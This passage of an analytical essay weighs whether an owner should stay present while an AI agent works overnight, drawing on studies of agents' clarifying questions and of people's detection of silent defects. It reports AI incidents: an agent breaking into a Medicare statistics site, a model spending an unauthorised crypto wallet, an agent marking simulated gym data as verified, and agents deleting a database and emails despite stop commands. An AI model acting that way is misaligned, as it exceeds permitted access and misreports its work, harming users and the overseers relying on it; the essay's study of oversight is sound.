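The agents could ask unlimited questions, but they stopped early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Agents could work out some of the others from the files, and a real client would probably have volunteered a few. But Luna and Flash did better still with complete requirements, which shows that they, at least, left out questions that mattered.

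*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain which questions agents miss. In its experiment, the researchers took 69 kinds of routine maintenance work, such as deleting old versions of a program, and changed only the wording of the instruction. They varied how clear the purpose was, how exactly the instruction identified the thing to change, and whether a mistake would spread to shared systems. They tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

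Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but vagueness about the purpose had a less regular effect. Claude Code running the model Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 30% of runs when the purpose was clearest, then in 34%, 63% and 50% as it became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is unclear, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user meant. This is similar to what Claude Code most often stops to do, which is to offer a choice between approaches. When the purpose is vague, the agent has nothing so definite to ask about. On this account, an owner who says "sort out the customer list" might get fewer questions than one who says "archive the inactive customers", even though the first instruction leaves more open.

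Higher stakes did not make the agents noticeably more careful. They acted in 65.5% of runs when damage would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread. They also guessed poorly. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 68% when the instruction named the target exactly to 9% when the target was least clear.

These were small or older models, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the usual requests for approval. The software around the model also made a large difference. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program and in 10.5% of runs in another program, OpenCode. Developers may get more questions from the same model by giving it an obvious way to ask them.

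### When the person does not know the answer

Even an agent that asks good questions can't learn something from a person who doesn't know it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout that keeps timing out. The user asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry will charge customers twice. The user hasn't seen the logs, so they can't warn the agent.

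Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements, and the user's first instruction covers at most two. The agent can question a simulated user, who has the same partial understanding. The agent can also discover every missing requirement from the project's code and records or by running an experiment.

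With a full specification, eight leading models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks at the first attempt. With the partial instruction they completed between 3% and 28%, and each model's rate fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, fell from 64% to 11%. Telling the agents to treat the request as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as a complete specification, raised the share of requirements they met at the first attempt by 16 to 34 points, but they still did far worse than with full information.

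In the checkout example, the agent mainly lacks a fact, namely that the earlier payments went through. Telling it so would be error detection. Nobody needs to tell it that customers shouldn't pay twice, just as nobody needs to tell a robot not to break a vase. The user can't supply the missing fact before the work starts, so nothing is lost if they leave then.

Being available later does help. After each failed submission, the simulated user saw a consequence, such as an order charged twice, and gave the agent a new instruction. These instructions raised the models' success rates to between 23% and 63% over up to four submissions. A user who was away all night couldn't have given them, and real customers would have paid twice in the meantime.

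Having the agent write a plan first made little difference. None of the three models tested this way completed more tasks, and two completed fewer, often because the agent stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures across all twelve models they had tested and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21 of these, the agent never fixed a violation that its own check had printed.

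Every missing requirement in TiGanEval is discoverable by design, so the benchmark can't show how often missing requirements are discoverable in real work. To estimate that, Liu and colleagues had people annotate 100 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions described earlier. The first instruction was incomplete in 56% of them. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

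That is encouraging for unattended runs, but the figure probably overstates what an agent could infer alone. The annotators counted any requirement the agent could have inferred from the session so far, including from errors it had run into and things the user had told it. An agent working overnight would see the errors but get no later messages from the user. The annotators also knew what each requirement turned out to be, which made clues to it easier to spot. Even by their estimate, users had to supply the other 48% themselves.

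### Gaps that appear during the work

In the original Upwork conversations where clients disclosed requirements after the first request, an average of 69.2% of those later requirements came in the first quarter of the conversation. This suggests that an early meeting could settle a good deal of what clients want. However, the first quarter of a conversation may not be the first quarter of the work, since message times don't show when the freelancer started coding.

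The other 31% came later. Some of those clients could perhaps have answered sooner if asked, while others may have discovered what they wanted by looking at early versions. Li and colleagues also left out jobs that depended on design because they are hard to grade objectively. Requirements may come even later in those jobs, since people seem especially likely to discover their design preferences by looking at early versions.

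Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied gaps that usually become visible only once an agent starts work. Their 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in querying databases, each contain three to five such gaps. One request is to count "quick" pit stops in motor races, but it doesn't define "quick". A simulated colleague supplies the missing information only if the agent asks about that gap.

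In the original tests, published in April 2026, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. On the software tasks, they solved 67% to 85% with all the information and 1% to 9% when they had to decide what to ask.

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks without letting it look at the databases. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both halves were often in the text. The agent evidently could not have found most of the gaps by reading the instruction more carefully.

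But an agent can look at a database before it starts changing anything. The experiment took away all access, so it doesn't distinguish gaps that a quick inspection would reveal from those that appear only deep in the work. In SWE-Clar, the agents could inspect the files while the client was still available. The shop owner could likewise stay while the agent looks through her records and tries the archiving on a copy. The agent might then find the shared accounts at half past five, before she goes home, instead of at midnight.

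Models now score much higher on these tasks than they did in April. The current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, has Muse Wonder 1.0 first at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale Labs runs the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in April and now scores 38%. But training can improve this skill. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking useful questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

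None of these scores measures how often ordinary instructions have gaps that only the person can fill. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking, and they rejected any gap an agent could fill by guessing or reading the materials. Every gap also had exactly one right answer, which the simulated colleague knew. Real owners are sometimes unsure, and an agent can often make a choice they would accept.

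### What a late answer is worth

If the owner stays all evening, she can answer questions as they come up instead of answering them all before six. But in one comparison, by Li and colleagues, Luna and Flash did worse when they could keep questioning the simulated client while they wrote the software. Luna's pass rate was 26%, compared with 49% when it had to finish asking first, and Flash's was 13%, compared with 39%. Both models were also worse at explaining the requirements afterwards.

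Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with the newer answers. Alternatively, an agent that can always ask later may put off questions it should have asked at the start. Either way, requiring these agents to ask first worked better than giving them a longer conversation. The result doesn't show that a person should leave, because the simulated client only answered questions, while a real owner who stayed could also look at the work and object to it.

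Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured more directly how much delay hurts performance. They removed one piece of information from each instruction, then supplied it at a fixed point in the work. The agent couldn't ask for it, so its skill at asking didn't affect the result. For tasks where the missing information was the goal, the table gives the share in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

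| When the agent learned the goal | Short tasks using online tools | Code repairs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 83% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 86% |
| 30% | 50% | 81% |
| 50% | 44% | 67% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 90% | 39% | 71% |
| Never | 40% | 46% |

The short tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, and the answer lost most of its value after the first few. For code repairs it was still useful very late, which makes them an exception to the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that information supplied after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than if it had never asked. The groups were small, so the ups and downs in the last column probably mean little. In the short tasks, information about which data to use stayed useful somewhat longer than information about the goal, but it too was worthless by 70% of the way through.

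Agents that decide for themselves when to ask questions may ask too late or not at all. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude halfway through. Newer models may ask earlier. But if the owner's agent waited that long on an overnight job, nobody would be in the shop to answer.

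An AI working overnight could still save its question for the morning. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a system for building software in which the agent can end an unattended run by asking questions. The work is kept, and once the person answers, the next run continues from there. The system's designers considered making the agent refuse to write code that depended on an open question, but decided against it. They argue that a person can foresee any decision that would invalidate a lot of work and settle it before the run.

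The checkout example is a problem for this argument, because the user didn't know that a retry would charge people twice. The arrangement works better for the shop, where the agent could archive the other accounts, leave the shared ones alone, and ask about those in the morning, with a short delay. But it doesn't help with a misreading that the agent hasn't noticed.

### Approving a plan before leaving

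Many coding agents can now write a plan, and an owner who reads it before she leaves may notice that the agent has misread her instructions. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about such plans. But six of them said they skimmed the plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply accepted them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One had learned to press Enter when repeatedly asked for confirmation.

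Some plans were wrong for reasons the agent could not have found in the code. One plan overlooked a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki, and a participant said other constraints existed only "in someone's head". Requirements could also change after the work had started, so no plan can settle all of them in advance.

Felder and colleagues built a tool, also called Waypoint, that makes the agent list its assumptions and mark which ones it found evidence for. The user can reject or comment on an assumption before approving the plan. In a study, 16 developers spent longer reviewing plans with the tool than ordinary ones and reported more control. They also raised more points about what the software should do and how to check it. The list can't include assumptions the agent fails to identify, although Waypoint has the agent reread its draft to look for them.

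Agreeing on a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. One of the practitioners had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave them out of the software. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan and relied on reading the resulting code line by line to catch mistakes.

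## Whether people notice when the AI has gone wrong

Reading an agent's work line by line protects the shop owner only if she would recognise a mistake. To catch the reversed date comparison, she has to look at the archive or the code and find a sign of the fault, such as Carla's name. Then she has to understand what it means, and stop the agent or undo the work while she still can. If people usually fail at one of these steps, less error detection is lost when they leave the agent unattended than it seems, because they would probably have missed the mistake anyway.

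Logs of developers' complaints can't settle this, because they leave out whatever nobody noticed. Experiments with known faults give better evidence.

### Whether anyone looks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the worry that people won't notice a machine's mistakes to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the machine fails. Later researchers, including Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in 1993, found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable, an effect they called automation complacency.

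Records from shared software projects show how often people now review agents' work. Programmers usually propose changes to these projects through pull requests, which others can review before accepting. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those cases all the reviewers were AI agents. Only about 30% of the agents' pull requests therefore had recorded reviews by people. People took part in 42% of the reviews of agent-written changes and 47% of those of human-written ones, so the low figure isn't simply neglect of machines' work. Some people may also have read the changes without commenting.

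### Code that passed its tests

In the main experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but violated a requirement. A written brief set out all the requirements, so nobody had to guess what was wanted. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, edit it, try it on their own examples or question the agent.

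People readily noticed the failures that the tests exposed, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. One said of the supplied tests and some others that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

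The researchers used logs of what people typed, ran and asked to work out how far each check got.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Share of those who did the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 | 54% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

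Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code.

Nearly everyone checked the agent's work, but almost half of those who did never saw any evidence of the fault. In one task, the agent's code added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work.

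The share of defects fixed by this route would have risen from 37% to only 40% if everyone had looked and the later rates had stayed the same, but to 68% if everyone who looked had produced revealing evidence. A rule requiring the shop owner to review the archive would therefore help her much less than knowing which customers to look up.

Participants also wore glasses that recorded their gaze. On average, their eyes moved around less in the tasks where they fixed the defect. But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, most of the differences in gaze disappeared, and one reversed. Gaze is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will find the fault. Time was a better guide. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They also spent more of that time not typing, which fits with stopping to think,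 but some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defects they found.

People may also have relaxed after a single success. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people. At least one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, so the setting may also have lowered detection overall.

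### Answers that seemed reasonable

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. Its interface, Magentic-UI, shows the user a trace, a list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran several tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked.

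One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website, said, "I'm just gonna trust it," and also ended with a wrong answer.

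In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, judged the agent's finished answers. They tried three new summaries of its work. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so easier questions may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly.

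For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the trace and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
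| Average time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the published percentages. The new display helped people find errors faster, but they found no more of them and were more confident when they missed one. The slight rise in correct judgements came entirely from cases where the AI's answer was right. People using the standard trace had rejected two of those answers. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. People could also use the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have made the displays matter less.

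Confidence may have risen because the new display repeated the agent's mistakes in a form that is quicker to read than a trace. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the display put a green tick beside that requirement.

Experts doing their own work may catch errors that AI agents would miss, which can make their help valuable even if they catch only a small share of the errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. The agents caught many errors themselves, so the person did not necessarily miss all the rest. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person often noticed results that made no scientific sense, particularly in charts.

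### Errors that came to light afterwards

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines failures outside the laboratory, using two public databases of AI incidents that rely largely on media reports. From 3,754 records, the researchers selected 695 incidents in which something had gone wrong between a deployed AI agent and the people who used or encountered it. They defined "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 453 incidents a person was involved in each thing the system did, and in the other 242 the system took the lead. The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several.

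In 152 incidents, or 22% of the collection, nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or the agent's later actions. This percentage doesn't measure how often people miss errors, because errors that nobody ever finds can't enter a public database and those that somebody catches at once rarely make the news.

The cases do show what people can miss. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report containing invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. In another case, similar to the shop's reversed comparison, an agent made by the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it blocked authorised users and let unauthorised ones in. More than 170 apps went live with the fault, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users.

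In 114 of the 152 undetected cases, a person was involved at every step, so involvement alone was not enough protection. In an extreme case of complacency from the same collection, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged on his last trip. The car gave him 13 warnings before it drove under a lorry and killed him.

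### Noticing too late

In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. The agent had taken the lead in 54 of these. In one, a Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS when it deleted the company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. An owner watching the screen would have had to read the command, understand it and press stop within that time. A person who can only watch and interrupt can do almost nothing to stop an action this fast, however good they are at spotting errors.

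Wang and colleagues found another 42 incidents in which people tried to intervene but failed to regain control. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin deleting her email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. Users of Replika, a companion chatbot, rejected its sexual advances, but it continued or became more insistent. At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

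All these people had detected the error, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because the message or control they used did not change what the system did. A study that counts how many errors people notice would score them as successes.

### Whether shorter work is easier to check

People who argue that short tasks are safer often assume that people catch a larger share of an agent's errors when it does less between checks. Developers already work as if this were true. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 agent systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown directly that people detect a larger share of an agent's errors when its runs are shorter or its changes are smaller.

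In the nearest test, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025, *When Should Users Check?*) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Participants checked either only at the end or also at a few points along the way. With the extra checks, they finished the whole task 13.5% sooner and spent 38% less time on each check, and 81% of them preferred this arrangement. The extra checks saved the most time when the error came early and added a little when it came late. These results cover time and preference, not the share of errors caught. Each check may have been quicker because it was easier, or because people were less careful.

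Two other experiments divided a question into parts instead of shortening an agent's run, with mixed results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked factual claims with advice from an AI. Those who checked each part of a claim separately did better when the advice was misleading but were no more accurate overall. They relied less on the AI in general, which is a disadvantage when its advice is good. Asking people to think about the usefulness of each supporting document made the results worse, perhaps because it took too much effort.

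In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had an AI split hard questions into parts and leave people the parts it was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search, but it did not rise on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suggest that the AI divided each conversation by subject, which doesn't help anyone see deception. The gains are only indirect evidence about whether people catch an AI's errors, because the AI answered many of the parts and put the final answer together.

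*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that language models became worse at finding the decisive error in a failed run as the run got longer. Longer runs also contained more minor errors that could distract a checker. People may well have the same difficulty, but this hasn't been tested.

People missed or failed to fix 61% of the silent defects even though each task asked for only a single function, so keeping tasks short is not enough by itself. In the earlier ten-step job, an owner who caught about 40% of errors gained nothing by checking every step instead of only the finished job. Checking small pieces separately is worthwhile only if the owner is noticeably better at checking them, or if catching an error early prevents later problems.

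The evidence for the second possibility is stronger. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators marked every step in 2,620 agent runs as right or wrong. One wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, and in 38.5% of runs the agent never detected its first mistake. A person who checks early can stop an error from spreading, even if they are no better at spotting it then than at the end.

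### Better tools or fewer people

Defenders of human checking can reply that low detection is a reason to help the checker rather than remove them. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, after they saw how their first three solutions had done. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks tested something relevant. The gain may be partly due to practice rather than feedback. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

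A better display can also help when it makes the fault itself visible. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested a diagram of an agent's steps with 20 participants. They correctly judged the work faulty in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram and 15 of 23 with it. The benefit depended on where the fault lay.

| Source of the fault | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction was wrong | 5 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
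| The agent did not do what it was told | 2 of 11 | 5 of 12 |

In one case, the instruction had mixed up which news articles should go to the messaging service Slack and which to a spreadsheet, and the diagram showed the two groups going to the wrong places. In another, the agent had accepted a fictional place on a job applicant's CV as a European location, and a diagram of the steps gave little sign of that. The diagram therefore helped most with faults that called for specification repair, though each row covers only two tasks. Every run in the study was faulty, so a display that merely made people suspicious would have scored just as well. The comparison by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included correct answers, so its lack of improvement is more informative.

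Help from another AI has a similar weakness. When Xu and colleagues showed people an AI's two most likely answers to hard questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The reply is right that a 39% detection rate is not a fixed limit on what people can do. Even that rate is useful, since it cut execution errors in the shop from 20% of jobs to about 12%. If the owner went home, the error rate would return to 20%, which matters a great deal if the agent is closing accounts and much less if she can restore every record.

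But better tools are not always a reason for the owner to stay. The diagram and the new display both help people review work an agent has finished, so she could use either in the morning. For catching mistakes, staying overnight helps only if she can spot one in time to prevent harm or before the agent builds more work on it.

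## What is lost when nobody is watching, and what can replace it

The shop owner goes home at six and comes back at nine the next morning. She can still explain then what she meant by "inactive" and read through the archive for mistakes. Since she can give both kinds of help when she returns, it isn't obvious what she loses by leaving.

Perhaps she mainly loses the chance to fix the specification, because only she has the information needed to do it. A colleague or a program can find a reversed date comparison, but neither can decide whether the wedding planner should stay. This makes her hard to replace, but it doesn't show that the agent will need her at midnight. The agents in SWE-Clar asked questions before they started and recovered more than half of what they had lost to missing information. In TiGanEval, the user didn't know the missing fact either.

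Perhaps error detection is the bigger loss, because she can answer questions before she leaves but can't inspect a mistake the agent hasn't made yet. That would settle the matter if only she could check the work. But tests can run while she is away, and people are far from perfect checkers even when they are present. In the experiment with silent defects, participants fixed only 39% of the defects with the code in front of them.

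Another answer is that she loses the chance to correct the agent early. She can make the same correction the next morning, but by then the agent may have built on the error or done something she can't reverse. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, a mistake the user could have corrected in one sentence but notices only when it is too late for a refund.

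### A fault in the first step

Suppose a job has ten steps, each with an independent 3% chance of going wrong. All ten go right about 74% of the time. If the owner watches, and catches and immediately fixes half the faults, the chance of an unfixed fault at each step falls to 1.5%, and all ten go right about 86% of the time. If she goes home instead, and in the morning finds and fully repairs half the jobs that went wrong, about 87% end up right, so the two approaches do about equally well if only the finished archive matters.

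Now suppose that a fault spoils its own step and every step after it, and that each step also sends letters to 200 customers. The owner can restore the records in the morning but can't recall the letters. If nobody is there, faults spoil an average of 1.5 of the ten steps before morning, and those steps send about 300 letters. If the owner is there and catches half of the faults at once, the averages fall to 0.8 steps and about 160 letters.

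An early misreading is the worst case. If the agent decides before the first step that "inactive" refers to logins, it draws up all ten batches from the wrong list. An owner who checked each batch, with a 50% chance of noticing the mistake each time, would stop the agent after an average of two wrong batches. This assumes that each check is independent, but someone who misses the mistake in the first batch may well miss it in the second, so her presence would probably help less than this.

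*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a record from a simulated software company that shows how long an early mistake can last. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone who looked at the screen during those turns could have asked why Alex hadn't answered, and would probably have found the mistake within a minute or two.

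### Ninety-five failed runs

The main part of the same study follows errors through runs in which no person took part. It covers 95 failed runs by six systems, each with several AI agents working together, mostly on research questions and programming. The runs came from two public collections. The researchers chose the first 20 to cover a range of lengths, then took others in batches balanced by length until their budget ran out, so the sample was not random. They also left out seven very long records.

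Claude read each record in full and labelled where the error began and what happened to it. Most of these labels have no human equivalent for comparison. But people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and in 59% of those Claude placed the start of the error within one step of it. Some disagreement is expected, because where an error began is a slightly different question from which mistake was decisive.

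In the runs from the larger collection, the error typically began 18% of the way through, and a further 67% of the run passed before the failure became visible. If the owner's fifteen-hour night followed this pattern, the error would begin at about 8:40 p.m. and become visible at about 6:45 a.m.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68. One agent assigned to verify facts about gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified anyway. An agent, tool or checker flagged a deviation in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so the same problem came back.

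These figures don't measure how often agents correct their own mistakes. If an agent noticed the evidence and fixed the problem, its run probably succeeded and so never entered a collection of failures. The figures do show that having the evidence in the record is not enough to ensure that an agent corrects its mistake. Similarly, when Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was working on the real internet.

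The study also gives some support to the view that a person is needed more to catch mistakes than to say what was meant. Only 4 of the 95 failures began with a defective request. In 10 others, the AI managing a team garbled the task or substituted another when passing it on, so the person's wording was not at fault. But most of these tasks were benchmark questions, which people write more carefully than a shop owner writes instructions on her way out.

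### Eighty-four days

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
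| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site has a security weakness | 88 |

The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything, so the direct harm appears to have been small. But the weakness was still there in September, and for almost three months the agency didn't know it needed fixing. OpenAI could have warned the agency twelve weeks earlier without watching the agent live, if someone had read the agent's record the next morning.

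The agent's task was to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the company's models accessed government websites during internal training and evaluation in ways "they were not authorised to". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

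These facts do not establish whether the agent misread the request or made an error in carrying it out. It may have taken the request as permission to use any data it could reach. Or it may have had the right aim and pursued it in a way it should have known was forbidden. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes a separate and more serious intrusion, into the AI platform Hugging Face, to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That may be true of the Medicare breach too, but the Hugging Face finding doesn't establish it.

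Whatever the cause, any competent observer could have recognised, without consulting the person who set the task, that the agent shouldn't break into a government website, but nobody looked in time.

The delay was not unusual. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October took place in May or June, and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. The block prevents some harm even if nobody notices what an agent is trying to do, while the monitoring can only shorten the delay before somebody finds out.

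The answer about time therefore fits best of the three, at least for mistakes that somebody will eventually recognise. Timing matters much less when the owner can reverse everything. If the agent only archives records and sends no letters, a mistake she finds at nine means some rework and perhaps a late start. Timing matters more when nobody has set a date for the later review, because a planned review doesn't protect anyone until someone carries it out.

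### What the agent can use when she can't be asked

The agent can answer some questions from the owner's past decisions and records. Her old emails might show that she has always counted phone orders as purchases, which would help clarify her instruction. The shop's files might include the separate spreadsheet that lists those orders, which would help correct a false belief about the shop. Such records can help considerably. People who annotated real coding sessions judged that an agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later. But records can't contain a decision she hasn't made, such as what to do about the wedding planner.

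She can also store preferences for the agent to follow every night, such as "never archive anyone with an unpaid invoice". These are easier to use than old emails because she wrote them as instructions. But they go out of date, and the agent has to judge whether an old rule covers a new case. She may not have meant the invoice rule to apply to a customer who disputes the bill. Predicting her answers from her past ones, as Christiano proposed, can cover cases that a fixed list doesn't, but it also works worst in cases unlike any she has dealt with.

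If the agent can't tell from records or preferences what the owner wanted, it can wait and ask her in the morning. Whether it should depends on how much harm the delay or a wrong guess would do. In the earlier example, where archiving had a 0.2 probability of being wrong, acting alone was worth 4 on average and letting the owner allow or stop it was worth 8. Waiting is therefore better if the delay reduces that value by less than 4. If the agent can make the archive easy to restore, it still won't know what the owner meant, but a mistake will do 2 units of harm instead of 20. Acting alone is then worth 7.6 on average, so waiting is better only if the delay reduces the value by less than 0.4.

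Saving a question for later also works only if the agent is willing to leave it open. Forlini describes a test in June in which an OpenAI model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission to spend the money, then reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and made a payment to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September. The model had noticed a question that a person should answer, which is often the hard part, but it settled the question itself in the way that let it finish.

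Developers try to influence such choices in advance. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful and also to avoid unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. These aims can conflict for an agent with an unanswered question at midnight, since carrying on gets the archive finished and waiting avoids the wrong letters. The white paper by Shavit and colleagues recommends, among other practices, that the people who build and deploy agents limit what an agent can do, set its default behaviour, monitor it automatically, and require approval for some actions. Limits, defaults and automatic monitoring keep working after the owner has left. Requiring approval works only if the agent stops and saves the question until she returns.

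### A test is only as good as its source

Tests can catch execution errors in place of a person, and they can run after every step without lapses in concentration. But a test only checks for the result its writer thinks is correct. If the agent thinks "inactive" refers to logins and writes a test to match, the test will fail when the date comparison is reversed, but it will pass when the agent's misreading leads it to archive Ben.

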